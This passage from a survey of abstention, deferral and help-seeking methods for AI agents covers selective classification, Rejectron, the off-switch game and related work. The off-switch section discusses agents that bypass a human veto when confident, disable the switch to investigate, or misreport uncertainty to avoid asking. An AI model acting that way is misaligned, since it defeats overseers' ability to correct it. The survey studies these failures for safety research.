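Designers often cannot weigh the loss from abstaining against the loss from an error, for instance because a wrong diagnosis and an hour of a doctor's time have no common unit. They can instead set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, the share of cases the program answers, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning a loss to abstaining. The program answers when the expected loss of its best answer is below a cutoff, abstains when it is above, and may have to randomize at the cutoff.

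A confidence score therefore only needs to put cases in the right order. A classifier that is right 90% of the time could avoid every error by abstaining on the lowest-scoring 10% of cases, if its score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this. They find that rescaling the scores to match observed accuracy, a common remedy, has little effect because it rarely changes the order.

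A program can also have a low error rate while answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three quantities at once: the error on accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the value gained after subtracting a penalty for each abstention. If no setting passes, their procedure reports the task as infeasible. The certificate assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the ones used to compute it.

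In the nature reserve, the right intervention was worth 10, the wrong one −20 and leaving the birds alone 0. A mistake is therefore 30 worse than the right intervention and abstaining is 10 worse, so *d* is one third and the manager should intervene only if it is at least two-thirds sure. The expected-value calculation gave the same threshold because Chow's rule is that calculation with abstaining added as an option, so the rule offers no separate reason to abstain. It also assumes that abstaining is equally bad whichever answer is right. That assumption fails in the flood case, where doing nothing was much worse if the hybrids counted as native.

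*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*. Ambiguity rejection applies where the classes overlap or the program's model is too simple to capture the true pattern. In either case, more data of the same kind will not help. Novelty rejection applies when a case is very unlike anything in training. Chow's rule deals with overlap, but it would not reject a strange bird that the program labels "native" with probability 0.97, since confidence scores can stay high out of distribution. A separate filter can compare each case with the training data before classification, but such a filter typically misses ambiguity because it ignores the classifier's output. The hybrids would need both checks.

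### Acting only where every hypothesis agrees

A stronger argument for abstaining does not rely on probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) consider a program that chooses among a fixed set of hypotheses, each a rule that labels every possible case. They assume that one of these rules is correct and that the training labels contain no errors. Training eliminates every hypothesis that mislabels an example. The program then labels a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree on its label, and otherwise abstains.

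Such a program never makes a mistake. The correct rule is always among the surviving rules, so when they all agree, their answer is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other method with this guarantee can answer more cases. If a method answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them. That rule might be the correct one, since nothing in the training data excludes it, so the answer could be wrong.

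A program can sometimes check whether the surviving hypotheses agree without listing them. Suppose the hypotheses are all the ways of dividing cases into two classes with a straight line, or with a plane in higher dimensions. The program can add the new case to its training data with one label, then with the other, and test each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If a line can do so both times, the surviving hypotheses disagree about the new case and the program abstains.

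The price is coverage. With *m* training examples and |*F*| hypotheses, coverage is at least

1 − (1/*m*) · [|*F*| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. (If there are fewer possible cases than hypotheses, their number replaces |*F*|.) With 1,000 examples, 20 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 98% coverage. With 1,000 hypotheses it guarantees only 30%, and with 1,500 it guarantees nothing. A program that always answers needs much less data, because its error depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hypotheses, its error would be at most about 1%. Removing that last 1% can therefore mean giving up most of the guaranteed coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct problems on which the loss of coverage really does grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, so a cleverer proof would not remove it.

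Infinite sets of hypotheses can be worse still. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a problem in which the cases lie along two facing arcs and the hypotheses are straight lines. However many examples the program sees, the hypotheses that still fit them agree only on a region of zero probability, so the program abstains on everything. This problem is contrived, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that straight-line classifiers can achieve useful coverage when the cases follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

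For an agent with a goal, the hypotheses become readings of the goal and the labels become actions. The agent acts if some action is best on every reading that fits its past, and otherwise takes the fallback. It doesn't need a probability for each reading or a common scale between them, the two inputs to the expected-value calculation that could not be obtained from training data. It can also act while some doubts remain. The coffee robot, for example, has to stop only if every route to the coffee goes through the vase.

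Only the guarantee of coverage depends on where new cases come from, so the guarantee against error holds under any distribution shift. After a shift, readings that agreed on every training case may disagree on almost every new one, and the agent then rarely acts. Armstrong's complaint that such an agent would hardly ever act is therefore correct for some sets of readings and new conditions but not others.

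The more serious weakness is the assumption that the correct rule is in the set. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop this assumption and show that a program that can abstain can still match the best available hypothesis, and that it abstains less often as it gets more data. But the best available hypothesis may be wrong. If none of the robot's readings gives the vase any value, they will all permit breaking it. Designers can guard against this by adding stranger readings, but each one gives the agent more occasions to stop.

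### Guarantees when new conditions can be anything

The coverage guarantee above assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for classifiers even when new cases come from any distribution, or from an adversary who has studied the classifier. No such guarantees existed before, even for very simple rules. The method combines abstention with unlabelled examples of the new cases.

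Abstention is necessary because training may contain no information about the new cases. If every training example is the same picture, no method can guarantee the correct label for a different one. Unlabelled examples are necessary because almost any trained classifier is wrong somewhere, and the new conditions may consist mostly of those cases. An adversary who finds one image that a filter misjudges can submit it repeatedly. Errors can also recur without an adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 has had no examples of COVID-19, and each new scan might pass as normal on its own. A program that examines scans one at a time will miss the warning sign of many unusual scans appearing close together.

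The simplest example is a rule that labels a number positive if it lies between two unknown endpoints. If the training data include some positive numbers, only the gaps between the outermost positives and the nearest negatives are uncertain, and a program that abstains there makes no errors. If every training number is negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring negatives. A program that labels a number only when every rule consistent with the training data agrees would then have to abstain on every new number. If the program has the new numbers as unlabelled examples, it can instead count how many fall in each gap, abstain on any gap that holds more than ten, and label the rest negative. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the program makes at most ten errors.

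Their general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any family of classifiers:

1. It fits a classifier *h* to the labelled training examples.
2. It searches the family for a rival that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new ones.
3. It abstains wherever *h* and the rival disagree, then repeats the search on the cases that remain. It stops when it can find no such rival.

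The correct rule belongs to the family and fits the training data, so it is a possible rival. If *h* were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new examples, the correct rule would qualify and the search would continue. So when the search ends, *h* is still wrong on at most a fraction ε of them. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and no round excludes a training example. Abstentions on familiar cases therefore also stay rare.

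With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples, the error rate on new cases and the abstention rate on familiar ones both shrink roughly as √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the family can fit. Without a shift, the error could shrink faster, as *v*/*n*, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general. For *v* = 10 and a million examples of each kind, their theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, at most about 3.4% abstention on familiar cases and 7% error on new ones. With ten thousand examples of each kind, the bounds rise to 29% and 57%, too weak to be useful in practice.

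The theorem puts no fixed limit on abstention in the new conditions, and none is possible, because if the new cases have nothing in common with the old, the right response may be to abstain on all of them. In one experiment, the researchers trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. A variant of the algorithm that compares training and test examples without using labels achieved high accuracy, and most of the letters it abstained on were capitals.

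For goals, the counterpart of unlabelled examples is a set of situations from the place where the agent will work, with no verdict on what to do in them. Before acting in a new reserve, the manager could study a season's photographs. If many of them showed birds that fit some of its readings of "native" but not others, it would decline to deal with those birds, but it would not stop working because of one odd bird.

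Rejectron thus avoids the paralysis of strict unanimity, but only because it counts errors without weighing them. If the odd bird were the last of its kind, trapping it would still count as one error among thousands. The theorem also assumes that the correct rule stays the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues mention detectors of illegal images. The law defines what is illegal, so the guarantee lapses if the law changes. For the manager, the guarantee holds if the wardens' idea of "native" already covered hybrids, but fails if they revise it because hybrids have arrived.

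### Stopping partway through a task

A classifier can abstain on one photograph and go on to the next, but an agent partway through a task has already changed its surroundings, and its next situation depends on what it has done so far. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting with an algorithm called SeqRejectron.

Their agent learns by imitating an expert. It has recordings of the expert in a training environment, showing each situation and action. It also has recordings of the expert in a new environment, where the same actions may have different effects, but these show only the situations. Dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city, for example, shows where a good driver went but not how the driver turned the wheel. From these recordings, the agent must produce a policy and a rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the training environment.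 In the new one, the total penalty it incurs before stopping should be little more than the expert's over the same stretch.

SeqRejectron starts from all the policies in a given set that reproduce every action the expert took in training. It picks one for the agent to follow and selects some of the others as *validators*. At every step, it compares the agent's next action with each validator's. The agent continues while they all agree and stops at the first disagreement. In CoinRun, "run to the wall" and "get the coin" would both match the expert's actions in training. If the agent followed one and the other served as a validator, the character would run right until the path to the coin diverged from the path to the wall, then stop.

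If every surviving policy served as a validator, the agent would stop far too often. It needs a small set that will usually stop it before it departs from what the expert would do, and it must choose that set without knowing what that is. Goel and colleagues use symmetry to show that such a set exists. Suppose eleven policies are drawn at random from the same pool, one as the challenger and ten as validators. The draws are interchangeable, so on any recording, the chance that the challenger first disagrees with the agent's policy strictly before all ten validators do is at most 1 in 11. Otherwise, the validators stop the agent no later than the challenger's first disagreement, if there is one.

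This shows that for any pool of challengers, some way of choosing validators works. The agent needs a single way that works against every challenger, and the minimax theorem of game theory implies that one exists. Because the expert's own policy is a possible challenger, validators chosen this way will usually stop the agent before it departs from the expert. To keep the failure rate at or below ρ, each set needs at most 1/ρ validators, rounded up, regardless of the task's length or the number of surviving policies. The algorithm draws several such sets and combines them, which makes failure even less likely.

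If the agent has *n* recordings of each kind and |Π| policies to choose from, its rate of stopping in training and its excess cost in the new environment (as a share of the largest possible cost) both shrink roughly as √(log |Π| / *n*). Halving them takes about four times as many recordings.

If Rejectron ran separately at each step of a task with *H* steps, the chances of error would add up, so each step would have to be *H* times more accurate. Accuracy improves only with the square root of the amount of data, so the agent would need *H*² times as many recordings, or 10,000 times as many for a task of 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this increase by judging each recording as a whole. The length of the task can still matter indirectly. If every step can add to the loss, a longer task has a higher maximum loss, and if the policy has separate settings for each step, there are more policies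 to choose from.

These results apply to policies that always do the same thing in the same situation. When policies choose at random, two of them may differ slightly at every step, with no single difference large enough to be alarming, so the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down on a landing pad. The agent learned from 30 recordings in still air and had 30 unlabelled recordings in wind. The researchers chose three validators by a shortcut instead of the procedure they had analysed. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. At a suitable threshold, the agent rarely gave up control in still air but did so reliably in wind. As the researchers loosened the threshold, handovers became rarer and the total penalty approached that of the agent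 flying alone.

The main guarantee counts no cost after the agent stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, trained on dry roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. Pulling over is safe, but other ways of stopping are not. An agent that copied an expert perfectly to the middle of a fast bend and then let go of the wheel would have no excess cost by this measure, even though the expert took the bend at that speed relying on being able to finish it. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes control at the stopping point and costs count to the end of the task. That version penalizes an agent for reaching a position the expert cannot recover from, but it needs an expert standing by. An agent that always stopped at once in the new environment would also satisfy both of the original requirements. Goel and colleagues can limit how often the agent stops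 there only if the training and new environments are fairly similar.

One advantage of SeqRejectron for handling goals is that it compares actions, so the goal never has to be specified. An agent can stop because two policies choose different actions, without knowing why they differ. But one of the policies has to act as the expert would. If none does, the guarantees weaken as the best available policy departs from the expert more often.

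### Learning where it is safe to act

An agent might instead learn from experience where its goal still applies. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) examines whether an agent can do this when a single mistake may outweigh all its gains and it has no mentor to ask.

In this model, the agent has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. In each of *T* rounds, it receives an input, a point in *n*-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits to the policy. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The origin represents fully familiar conditions, where the reward for committing is positive, and distance from the origin measures how far out of distribution an input is. The reward for committing can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar rewards. The agent learns this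 reward only when it commits. Its regret is the total reward of an agent that makes the better choice in every round, minus its own total reward.

The first of two impossibility results concerns recklessness. Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every option at least once. Suppose the payoff from committing is 1 minus *L* times the input's distance, and the average distance is infinite, which can happen when extreme inputs are rare but sufficiently extreme. An agent that commits in the first round whatever the input then has infinite expected regret. So does an agent that waits a fixed number of rounds first, or one that commits only with some fixed probability. An infinite average is a strong assumption. With a finite average, the expected loss from one careless trial is also finite, though it may still be enormous.

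The other result shows that caution also has limits. Suppose that in each of *T* rounds the input lies at distance *T* from anything familiar, and that committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − *LT*. The agent can find out which only by committing, so it has no safe way to experiment. With *T* = 1,000 and *L* = 1, one trial loses 999 if committing is harmful, while never trying forgoes a total of 1,000 if it is beneficial. Whatever the agent does, its regret may grow in proportion to *T*, so its average regret per round need not approach zero.

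Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the origin. The region is larger for longer runs because there are more rounds in which to make up for a mistake. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with *L* = 1 no single mistake loses much more than 14. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until it can conclude with high confidence that committing there does harm, then abstains in that cube from then on. The region stays the same size throughout a run, but Liaw and Plaut suggest that future versions could extend it outward from cubes that have proved safe.

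If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, expected regret is at most on the order of

(*L* + σ²) · *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · Pr(distance ≥ ln *T*),

where σ² measures the noise in the observed payoffs. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers the chances the agent passes up by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so average regret per round tends to zero.

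It may do so very slowly. For one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds, and *L* + σ² equal to 1, the first term is about 1.9 per round before any constant factor. An agent that always abstained could lose at most 1 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length. The bound is much weaker for inputs with more dimensions, and a camera image has thousands. The theorem shows that cautious learning without a mentor is possible in principle, but the rate it proves is too slow to show that the method would work on realistic inputs.

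Two of its assumptions are hard to apply to goals. One is that similar inputs have similar payoffs. Whether a difference matters depends on what people value, as in the example of the mirror-imaged dog, so a measure of similarity that made the assumption true would already contain much of the missing goal.

The other assumption is that the agent observes the true payoff, with some noise, whenever it commits. This is reasonable when failures are obvious, as with a crash. But when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal, the agent observes the proxy instead of the true payoff. If the cameras count hybrids as native birds, guarding hybrid nests raises the manager's score, and the algorithm will keep committing when it should stop.

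### When there is no right answer

All these guarantees assume that there is a right answer. Chow's probabilities are for a true label, Rejectron assumes that its family of rules contains the correct one, and SeqRejectron assumes that the expert would have taken a definite action where the agent stopped. The methods still run if nobody has settled whether hybrids are native. The two readings then recommend different actions, and the manager declines to choose between them. This seems more defensible than acting on a probability of 0.6 when there is no fact for it to describe.

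But the guarantee of zero errors means nothing where no answer would have been an error. More data won't help either. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's setting, each new example can rule out hypotheses, so the agent tends to abstain less as it learns. If the concept is unsettled, however, no observation rules out either reading, and the manager will decline to deal with any hybrid, year after year, until someone decides what "native" covers.

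Abstaining also has effects. If the manager leaves the hybrids alone, they breed, and if "native" means unmixed, the manager is then allowing the loss of the birds it was told to protect. Chow's rule assigns abstaining a single fixed penalty, Liaw and Plaut set its payoff at 0, and SeqRejectron's main guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterward. None of them lets the value of abstaining depend on how the goal is read. When doing nothing is acceptable under some readings but not others, a rule that requires unanimity cannot select it either. Designers would need a fallback that is tolerable under every reading, such as moving the hybrids to a separate enclosure until the wardens decide.

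## The case for asking someone else

A manager that leaves the hybrids alone until the wardens decide could also ask them what to do. Asking can produce a right decision that the agent can reuse in similar cases, while abstaining can at best avoid a wrong one. But asking takes up the time of the person asked, things can go wrong during the wait, and the answer may be wrong.

### Comparing the agent with the mentor

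Chow's rule sets the same penalty for every abstention. In practice somebody then has to decide the case, and that person will be better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the loss the mentor would incur, and called the result *learning to defer*. The agent hands over a case *x* when

*L*ₘ(*x*) + *c*(*x*) < *L*ₐ(*x*),

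where *L*ₘ is the mentor's expected loss, *L*ₐ is the agent's own, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and the program's best label for a photograph has a probability of 0.7, so answering has an expected loss of 0.3. If an ornithologist labels 90% of such birds correctly and a consultation adds a loss of 0.05, asking has an expected loss of 0.15 and the program should ask. If the ornithologist is right about only 70% of them, asking has an expected loss of 0.35, and the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting unpigmented melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. A confidence threshold would still send those patients to the doctor. If the mentor's loss is the same on every case, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

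The simplest way to apply the rule is to train the agent alone, estimate separately how often the mentor is right, and compare that estimate with the agent's own confidence. This works with enough data and a flexible enough model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how it can fail otherwise. Suppose a program can separate two classes only with a straight line, and its cases come from two groups. No straight line works in the larger group, but the mentor labels every case there correctly. A straight line would do well in the smaller group. If the program learns alone, it chooses the line with the fewest errors overall, which suits neither group. Adding a confidence threshold afterwards does not change the line. If the program learns to label cases and when to hand them over at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the mentor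 and fit its line to the smaller one.

Their method treats "defer" as one more label. The true label always counts as correct, and "defer" also counts as correct on training examples the mentor got right. In 200 simulated problems of the two-group kind, this raised the joint accuracy of program and mentor by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the separate method, but only when the program was not trained to predict the labels of examples the mentor got right. With the other settings they tried, it matched the separate method.

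The advantage of joint training also depends on the amount of training data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognized five of ten classes of photograph and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for training the two parts separately. With the full training set, the gain averaged about one percentage point across experts of varying skill. In a test on offensive tweets, the two methods did about equally well.

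That test also showed that a classifier and an expert can be more biased together than either is alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for the two combined by the separate method. Joint training did not significantly reduce the combined gap.

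When an agent's goal may have stopped applying, the main obstacle to learning when to defer is getting suitable data. The agent needs past cases that show both the mentor's decision and the right answer, and these must resemble future cases. A deferral rule trained on photographs of non-hybrid birds has to extrapolate to estimate how well wardens judge hybrids.

### Why an agent cannot learn everything by trial

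An agent without such records might learn by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this can fail. The agent starts with two possible actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can't leave either state. It can't tell at the start which action is which, and by the time it has tried one, it is too late to switch. Over *T* steps, the wrong choice earns *T* − 1 less reward than the right one.

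Most guarantees for learning agents exclude traps the agent can't escape, by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that somebody periodically returns the agent to the start. Other guarantees measure only how well the agent does from its current position. An agent in a trap where every action is equally good meets that standard perfectly, because it has no better option.

Even that lenient standard is dangerous to pursue. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. They assume that no course of action in the real environment gives near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out a world where one more attempt at some course of action unlocks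 permanent maximal reward, and it would fail in that world if it gave up. If some attempts carry at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, endless attempts make its destruction certain, unless it first loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which they call incapacitation.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its rate of deferring falls to zero. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with inescapable traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, while agents that explored for themselves fell into the traps.

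No real machine can run the full version of Mentee, because it weighs every environment a computer could simulate. Its guarantee also does not rule out Mentee generalizing badly and destroying itself while acting on its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described in a later section, also queries a mentor.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces probabilities over whole environments with a measure of similarity. In each of *T* rounds, the agent receives an input *x* and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do, and the agent does the same. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) of action *y* is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of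 avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is this probability for the mentor minus the same probability for the agent.

The agent never observes a payoff, since in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so unlike Liaw and Plaut's mentorless agent, it has no score to misread.

To use a past answer in a new case, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

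|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

If *x* and *x*′ are similar, doing in *x* what the mentor would do in *x*′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in *x*. The constant *L* limits how fast the danger can grow as *x* and *x*′ get further apart.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, at least 90% of sections never receive a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the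 agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. Another is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The algorithm has two parts:

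1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. Now and then it asks the mentor at random and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Before acting, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.

The random questions limit how many times the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The distance check limits the harm from each departure, because local generalization implies that an action that passes the check adds at most *L*ε to the risk. Total regret is therefore at most the number of departures times *L*ε. A smaller threshold ε lowers the limit on harm per departure but leads to more questions, so the designer sets ε according to the length of the run.

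With the settings in the 2025 paper, one-dimensional inputs, *L* = 1 and 100 million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The total added risk is about 1%, and the agent asks in about 1% of rounds. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. Both percentages are smaller for longer planned runs. Within a single run, however, the accumulated risk does not shrink, and the total number of questions keeps growing even as the agent asks less often.

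An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward in an environment where its actions can have permanent effects. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have reached Heaven falls further behind at every later step. They split the shortfall into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent reaches, and the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have.

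The same algorithm limits both parts. Because it doesn't use payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Some of those functions describe the chance of ending up in a particular set of situations, so an agent that does well on all of them cannot end up far from where the mentor would have gone. Average regret per step and the rate of asking both tend to zero. An agent could easily achieve the first alone by always asking, or the second alone by never asking.

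### What the guarantee requires

The number of questions the agent must ask grows quickly with the number of dimensions *n* needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 result, both the rate of asking and the average regret after *T* rounds shrink roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). With one dimension and a million rounds, that is about 3%. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and reaching 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds. The agent begins with no knowledge, so it has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples would help considerably, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

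The agent also needs exact distances between situations. It doesn't need to know *L* or how the inputs are encoded, but it must be able to tell how far the present case is from the nearest relevant one. In effect, this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. (A later section covers how real detectors perform, including in CoinRun.)

The measure of distance must also reflect the differences that matter. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they say, a suitable encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. This preserves the assumption but makes it depend on finding such an encoding. A camera may place a hybrid very close to a native bird, and the manager would then act without asking when it should ask. Liaw and Plaut's measure of similarity has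 the same weakness.

### Why an agent would accept a veto

These algorithms ask a mentor because their designers programmed them to. An agent that plans for itself might work out that it would score better by ignoring the mentor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such an agent would have a reason to defer instead.

In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is *U*. The robot aims to maximize *U* but is uncertain what it is, whereas the human knows. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human approve or veto it. A rational human approves exactly when *U* is at least 0, so proposing has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting at once, E[*U*], and the value of switching off, 0. It is strictly higher than both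 if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The gain is again the value of information, which here comes from the human's decision to approve or veto.

Suppose the reserve manager proposes to guard the hybrids' nests, which is worth 10 if hybrids count as native and −20 if they don't:

| Probability that hybrids count as native | Guard at once | Switch off | Propose to a warden who never errs | Propose to a warden who errs 5% of the time |
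|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the manager's confidence that its plan is good is 0.6, it gains a lot by proposing the plan to the warden, even if the warden sometimes errs. At 0.99, a perfect warden is still worth consulting, but one who errs 5% of the time would block more good plans than bad ones, so the manager does better by going ahead. At 1, any chance of error makes the manager bypass the warden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last point in general, and they don't regard bypassing the human as always wrong, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

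The incentive to defer also depends on what each side knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side sees only part of the situation, and an agent that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. Giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to a point the original authors had also noted, that an agent able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, investigate, and only then decide.

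The theorem applies to an agent that knows its goal is in doubt, but an agent with a misgeneralized goal may have no such doubt. If it has settled on the wrong reading, it resembles the bottom row of the table and will treat a warden's veto as a mistake. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that settled goals are the normal case, but offers no proof. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. He intends help-seeking as part of how designers train an agent to be uncertain about its objective, not as a way to catch one that has already gone wrong, so his answer to the objection works only if that training succeeds.

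Some designers avoid relying on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for accepting correction, even when the agent is sure what people want.

### When the mentor's concepts fail too

A warden may never have seen a hybrid either. The ask-for-help theorems don't address this problem because they define regret relative to the mentor, so an agent that guesses as the mentor would has no regret, even if the guess is wrong. Plaut points out that using another AI system as the mentor doesn't remove the problem, because that system may also misgeneralize.

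One reply is that a situation can be unfamiliar to an agent but familiar to people. The coffee robot has never encountered a vase, but anyone it asks has seen one. Mentors can often find out more, too. The doctor in Madras and colleagues' example can order further tests, and a warden can send a feather for genetic analysis. This reply covers many ordinary cases, but not that of Friedl and colleagues' engineer, who misses subtle bugs however often the system asks.

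Another reply is that the mentor needs to be safe but not necessarily right. Mentee outperformed a mentor that knew only where the traps were. A warden who doesn't know whether hybrids are native may still know not to shoot the last of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an agent for a task if no available mentor almost always avoids catastrophe. This advice is sensible before deployment, but it doesn't help an agent that meets a new kind of situation afterwards.

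In new conditions, it is safer for an agent to ask a mentor "What would you do?" than to propose a plan and rely on the mentor's approval, as in the off-switch game. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize it as dangerous. The same mentor might approve that sequence if the agent proposed it. Asking what the mentor would do is also more limiting, since the agent never carries out a good plan that the mentor would not have thought of.

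In the off-switch game, the human already knows what the plan is worth, so a veto is evidence of that worth. If the concept is unsettled, mentors such as the wardens have no such fact to report, but they may have the authority to decide what the manager's goal means. This gives the manager a reason to ask that doesn't weaken as it becomes more confident. It also gives asking an advantage over abstaining, which leaves the question open.

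Asking someone else works only if the manager's wording of the question doesn't determine the decision. The manager could describe the hybrids to the wardens both as the last carriers of native genes and as the first wave of an invasion, and keep the birds in a separate enclosure if the two descriptions lead to different answers.

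## The case for choosing by the worst plausible case

Suppose the wardens are away and a flood is coming. The manager has to do something about the hybrids, but neither its training nor anyone within reach gives it a probability that they count as native. To calculate expected value, it would have to make that number up. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*, meaning that the agent has no single justified probability, only a set of them. The agent can respond by using *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Economists developed the rule to explain, and partly to defend, a common pattern in how people bet.

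### Ellsberg's urn

The pattern comes from a thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
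| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet whose chance of winning they know.

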